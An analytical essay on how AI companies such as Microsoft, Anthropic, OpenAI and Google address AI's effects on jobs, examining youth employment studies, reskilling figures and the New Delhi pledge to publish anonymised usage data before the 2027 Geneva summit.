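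Economists have a second answer, comparative advantage. Even if AI is better at everything, it makes sense to use scarce AI where it is most valuable and leave the rest to people. This protects employment but not wages, since nobody will pay a person much more than it costs to have AI do the same work. That limit on wages falls as AI gets cheaper, and Altman said in Washington that he wanted to make AI "too cheap to meter".

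### Young workers in 2026

Employment studies published in 2026 do not settle how much AI has affected young people's jobs. Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France (2026), in *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people*, reported that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but found no discernible fall in the total number employed. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). Youth hiring in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, which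 suggests that the decline had at least partly another cause.

These studies support the executives' claim that AI had not caused mass unemployment. The American and French results are consistent with firms keeping their existing staff but hiring fewer beginners. If firms are doing this, it weakens the idea that skills are the main problem, because people in their early twenties have just finished their education and are probably more comfortable with AI than their older colleagues.

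Some of the cuts may also be a response to forecasts about AI more than to the technology itself. In a December 2025 Harvard Business Review survey described by Outlook India, 60% of organisations had reduced their headcount in anticipation of AI, 21% of them substantially, while only 2% attributed major cuts to AI systems already in use. Altman complained in Washington that almost every company that lays people off now blames AI, "whether or not it really is about AI". Executives who predict that AI will soon automate office work have presumably contributed to this.

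### People trained and people hired

On training, Microsoft deserves some credit for publishing a result. Between January and December 2025 it trained 5.6 million people in India, and it said these programmes had enabled more than 125,000 people to find "jobs or entrepreneurial opportunities". That is about one trainee in 45, though many of the others were probably students or already employed. Microsoft did not say how many of the 125,000 would have found work without the training, so the figure does not show that the training produced 125,000 jobs.

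Neither Pichai's speeches nor Altman's keynote includes a figure for jobs obtained. Even totals of people trained can make a programme look better than it is, depending on whom the organiser counts. According to Outlook India, more than 1.85 million people had signed up for FutureSkills PRIME, an Indian government training portal, by August 2025, and about 337,000 had completed their courses.

Few critics of reskilling oppose training, but most want other measures too. UNI Global Union reported that after the Paris summit, Hoffman called for more investment in skills alongside collective bargaining. Training can help a worker compete for a job, but if ten people want the same job, training all ten still leaves nine without it. India's chief economic adviser, V. Anantha Nageswaran, focused on the demand for workers. According to Outlook India, he said that his country could not adopt AI passively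 and had to deliberately align it with mass job creation.

AI can also change the jobs that remain. Sandrine Larizza, a trade unionist at France's public employment service, told the unions' counter-summit in Paris that generative AI was answering emails to the unemployed in place of staff. According to VOA, she described "a division into micro-tasks on the assembly line" and a loss of meaning. Her job had been unbundled in Chandok's sense. He expected people to rebuild their jobs around better tasks, but in most workplaces the employer decides which tasks are left.

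The companies' best reply is that they do not control hiring at other firms. A software supplier cannot guarantee anyone a job at a bank or a hospital, and teaching general AI skills is sensible because nobody knows which occupations will grow. Smith was right that employers have to do their part. Microsoft is also going beyond running courses by adding AI to the Indian government's job-matching service and encouraging its partners and customers to offer jobs there. If change is as slow as Briggs and Dong's history suggests, there is time for these efforts to work.

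On Suleyman's timetable, most office tasks would be automated by August 2027, before Microsoft's training target for India falls due in 2030. The companies also report little about the people they have already trained. A company with 5.6 million trainees could ask a sample of them a year later whether they have a job and what it pays, and ask the same of similar people who did not take the course.

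## The joint promise at New Delhi to publish data on AI use

At New Delhi, all four companies promised to publish data on how people use their AI systems. India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the promise on 19 February 2026 as one of two voluntary pledges, together called the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. In the other, the companies agreed to test their systems in more languages and cultural settings, especially those of the Global South.

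### What the companies agreed to do

The companies promised to publish "statistical insights derived from anonymised, aggregated and taxonomized usage data" by the next AI summit, according to Millennium Post's *Leading AI firms, innovators make ‘New Delhi AI Impact Pledge’*. "Taxonomized" means sorted into categories, such as occupations or types of task. A company can publish the figures itself or contribute them to an international project, so Microsoft's offer of data for the World Bank's planned index of AI adoption would presumably count.

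Vaishnaw told the summit that the data would support policymaking "on jobs, skills, and economic transformation", according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Announcement of New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* (2026). Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* reports that the pledge's official purpose also includes productivity. Jobs are the first reason given for collecting the data, but the companies do not have to publish anything about jobs. A ranking of countries by how much their people use a chatbot would probably satisfy the pledge, since it would be anonymised, aggregated and sorted into categories.

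The companies also hope that better measures will "help advance adoption and opportunity". If a table shows that people hand most invoice processing to AI, a labour ministry can use it to see which clerks may need help, and a sales team can use it to decide which firms to call.

Meta, Amazon, the Canadian developer Cohere and four Indian developers (Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani AI and Soket) joined the four companies, according to The Asia Group. That makes eleven signatories, but Singh and colleagues count thirteen, and Vaishnaw called twelve people to the stage.

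The New Delhi pledge improves on the Seoul AI Business Pledge, which set no deadline and mentioned jobs only as something AI would create. The Seoul safety commitments were specific because they included a deadline, a public document and a condition under which a company would have to change course. The New Delhi pledge has only the first two. If a company's figures suggested that its product was eliminating jobs quickly, the pledge would only require the company to publish them.

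### What the pledge leaves open

The companies did not agree on what to count, and the choice can reverse a result. Suppose an AI developer has 101 customers: 100 office workers who each ask for help ten times a day, and one firm whose software sends 10,000 tasks a day with nobody involved. Automation then accounts for 91% of use if the developer counts requests, but 1% if it counts customers. Both figures are correct, and the developer can publish whichever it prefers.

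They did not agree on how often to publish, either. According to Millennium Post, they recognised that good measures "enable meaningful comparison over time", but they could satisfy the pledge with a single report before the deadline, which would not be enough to show a trend.

Brookings' *Counting AI* recommends that the National Institute of Standards and Technology lead the development of US standards for measuring AI use. It also proposes an index that would combine official surveys with AI providers' records to track adoption by sector and region. Without common standards, each company will probably use its own categories, and readers could not add Google's figures to OpenAI's or tell whether two reports differ because of the companies' customers or their categories.

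The Asia Group expects companies to report their progress through existing channels such as the Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework, a questionnaire for AI developers that grew out of a G7 agreement. At an event recorded by Brookings (2026), Elham Tabassi, who directs its AI work, called such frameworks "a credible mechanism for demonstrating responsible AI practice". They make a company's answers public, so journalists and researchers can hold the company to them. But companies write the answers themselves, and the G7 designed the process around the risks of advanced AI, not employment. A company could truthfully report that it had published usage statistics without being asked whether they showed anything about work.

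Unions have no role in the arrangement that Millennium Post describes. The companies intend to work with governments and local organisations on testing AI in different languages, but made no similar offer to workers on the usage data. This is a missed chance, because union members often know things the data cannot show, such as whether their employer stopped replacing departing staff after buying an AI system. The employers who signed the Paris pledge on trustworthy AI had already agreed to involve worker representatives in decisions about the technology.

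### Amodei's case for the pledge

Dario Amodei made the fullest case for the pledge in his keynote. About 150 of the roughly 770 words in the transcript, Digital Watch's *Keynote-Dario Amodei* (2026), are about economics. He named three risks of AI: models' autonomous behaviour, misuse by individuals and governments, and economic displacement. He said AI would "greatly grow the economic pie", but that because it was happening so fast, "it may lead to a time of disruption" that companies and governments would have to manage together.

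Amodei presented the Economic Index as the kind of work the pledge called for. In Paris he had asked governments to measure AI's effects, and in New Delhi he offered to help the Indian government do so by exchanging information. He also offered to hold meetings with economists, labour leaders and policymakers on adapting to those effects.

The offer went further than the pledge because officials who exchange information with a company can ask it their own questions instead of relying on what it chooses to publish. Labour leaders would also attend the meetings. But Amodei gave no date for them and did not say whether labour leaders would have any influence over what Anthropic measures.

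In the same five-minute speech, he announced that Anthropic had opened an office in Bengaluru and formed partnerships with Infosys and other large Indian companies. India had become Anthropic's second-largest market, according to Nolan. The Asia Group reports that Infosys, one of India's biggest IT services firms, will build Claude and the coding tool Claude Code into its own AI platform, starting with telecoms.

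IT services firms employ many programmers, the occupation that scored highest on Anthropic's measure of exposure to AI. The partnership may help Infosys win more work and keep its staff, or it may allow clients to get the same software from fewer programmers. Infosys's staffing records from before and after the partnership began would help show which happened. Anthropic could ask for those records and, if Infosys agreed, publish the results under the pledge.

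Amodei did not discuss this in his speech. *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says* (Perrigo, 2026) reported little mention of the threat to India's technology workers from tools such as Claude Code, which the executives were promoting in their keynotes. Amodei also suggested that advanced AI might bring India annual growth of 25%, though he conceded that this might "sound absurd". At that rate, the economy would be about nine times as large after ten years. That would leave plenty to share with displaced programmers, but growth alone would not ensure that they received any of it.

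Amodei had given much starker warnings outside the summits. In May 2025 he told Axios that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. He also suggested a tax of perhaps 3% on AI companies' revenue, which governments would redistribute. His essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), published a few weeks before the New Delhi summit, repeated the forecast about entry-level jobs and argued for progressive taxation.

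His New Delhi keynote included neither the forecast nor a tax. He may have had innocent reasons for leaving them out, since he had only five minutes, the forecast was uncertain, and the Indian government could act immediately on an offer of data. But a minister who heard only the keynote would have expected "a time of disruption" without knowing that the speaker thought up to one in five workers might be unemployed.

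### What the companies have published

Anthropic and Microsoft have both published research on AI and work since the summit. The table also includes OpenAI's earlier study of ChatGPT, to show what a report from that company might contain.

| Company | Publication | Date | What it covers about work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Economic Index | March 2026 | The work tasks for which people use Claude |
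| Anthropic | Paper on "observed exposure" | March 2026 | Unemployment and hiring in the occupations most exposed to AI |
| Microsoft | Work Trend Index | May 2026 | A survey of 20,000 workers who use AI, with records from Microsoft's office software |
| Anthropic | Economic Index, with a user survey | June 2026 | Users' expectations about their jobs and pay |
| OpenAI | Study of ChatGPT use | September 2025, before the pledge | The division between work and personal use |

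On its Transparency Hub, a web page about its voluntary promises last updated on 23 July 2026, Anthropic lists its economic research as work towards the New Delhi commitments. It had published six editions of the Index by then, but four came out before the summit, so the pledge probably changed little at Anthropic. The company also lists this research under the Seoul AI Business Pledge and the G7's code of conduct for AI developers. That is legitimate, but it makes it hard to tell whether any of the three promises changed what Anthropic did.

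OpenAI had also started publishing data on AI use before the pledge. The World Economic Forum's *This month in AI* repeated OpenAI's description of its ChatGPT research as "the largest study to date" of how people use the chatbot. Like Anthropic's first report, the study left out business customers. It covered only consumer accounts, and only about 30% of their use was for work. A repeat of the study would meet the pledge's deadline but miss much of the use that matters most for employment.

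Microsoft analysed trillions of anonymised records from Microsoft 365, its office software, and surveyed workers in ten countries for its *2026 Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2026). It opens the report with the line "As AI and agents take on execution, our own agency expands" and then asks whether organisations are "built to capture" the opportunity. Microsoft presents its measurements as reassurance. Like Anthropic's user survey, Microsoft's covered only people who use AI.

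Google holds a different kind of record because many people encounter its AI in a search engine or email program without seeking it out. Statistics on this use could show how far AI has spread among workers who would never open a separate chatbot. They would be less informative about jobs, since a person who reads an AI summary of search results has not necessarily handed any work to AI.

### Anthropic's money for research and first jobs

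Anthropic also funds research that usage data cannot replace. Its Economic Futures Program, which began in June 2025, offered grants of $10,000 to $50,000 for studies of AI's economic effects. In June 2026 the company committed $200 million to a new Economic Futures Research Fund, which will pay for large trials and for evaluations of "promising public policies".

Researchers could use such a trial to test wage insurance, which tops up the pay of people who lose a job and have to take a lower-paid one. They would offer it to some displaced workers and not to others, then compare the two groups' incomes a few years later. The results would help show how to share the benefits of AI, which Amodei left vague in Paris. However, the fund will pay only to find out which policies work, and governments would still have to pay to introduce them.

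Another Anthropic programme, Claude Corps, will train 1,000 people early in their careers and pay them to spend a year at American non-profits, with initial funding of $150 million. Most of the training pledges at the summits did not come with a job. The programme is for roughly the age group in which Anthropic's own research had found a fall in hiring. Anthropic counts it towards the Seoul AI Business Pledge.

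Claude Corps costs about $150,000 a place. At that price, a year's work for one million young people would cost $150 billion, which would have to come from governments rather than a company's social programme. Each place also lasts only a year, and Anthropic cannot promise an entry-level job at the end of it.

### How outsiders judged the pledge

The computer scientist Stuart Russell cautiously welcomed the New Delhi commitments. "That there were any commitments at all is a good sign," he told Nolan, adding that he hoped they would lead to binding international agreements on safety. Mark Brakel, policy director at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, was less satisfied. He said people had discussed many risks in the corridors "with greater urgency than ever", but that these risks were missing from the official outcome.

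Brakel's examples were child safety, national security and loss of control over AI, and Russell was thinking of people's physical safety. Neither was mainly concerned with work. To them, a pledge about usage statistics and languages was a distraction from the summits' original subject, though someone worried about unemployment could see it as overdue.

Mishi Choudhary, a technology lawyer and civil liberties activist, complained about how the whole summit treated jobs. "Lots of correct words were used to feed an insidious narrative of inevitability," she told Perrigo, and she was still waiting for a discussion of "job eliminations". The data pledge only partly addresses her complaint. It could supply evidence for such a discussion, but it is based on the assumption that AI will spread, and the data would show only how. Usage data cannot settle whether an employer should replace people with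 AI at all.

Russell hopes for binding agreements, but Michael Kratsios, the White House's representative in New Delhi, said, "We totally reject global governance of AI." Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told Perrigo that the most advanced AI comes almost entirely from the United States and, to a lesser extent, China, so other countries have little leverage over how companies develop it.

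Governments have more leverage over jobs, because the employers are within their borders. The Indian government can ask a bank in Mumbai how many people it employs, which AI systems it has bought and whether it has stopped recruiting graduates, all without OpenAI's permission. It could then compare the bank's answers with the AI companies' usage figures for banking. The New Delhi pledge would be much more useful to a government that did this than to one that only waited for the reports.

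### The Geneva deadline

The companies have until the Geneva summit, on 21 and 22 June 2027, to publish their figures. The Partnership on AI, a coalition of technology companies, universities and campaign groups, is already preparing for the summit. Its *Building Momentum from Delhi to Geneva* (2026) describes plans for regular calls, starting in spring 2026, to align members' expertise with the summit's objectives. The coalition's main interest is "assurance", which means checking whether AI systems are as trustworthy as their developers claim.

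The same approach would suit usage data. An independent reviewer could relabel a sample of conversations under strict privacy rules and check whether the results matched the company's. For the first Economic Index, Anthropic relied on its own reviewers.

If the Swiss hosts want to compare the companies' figures, they will need to settle the categories well before June, because companies can apply new labels to future conversations but not to ones they have already deleted.
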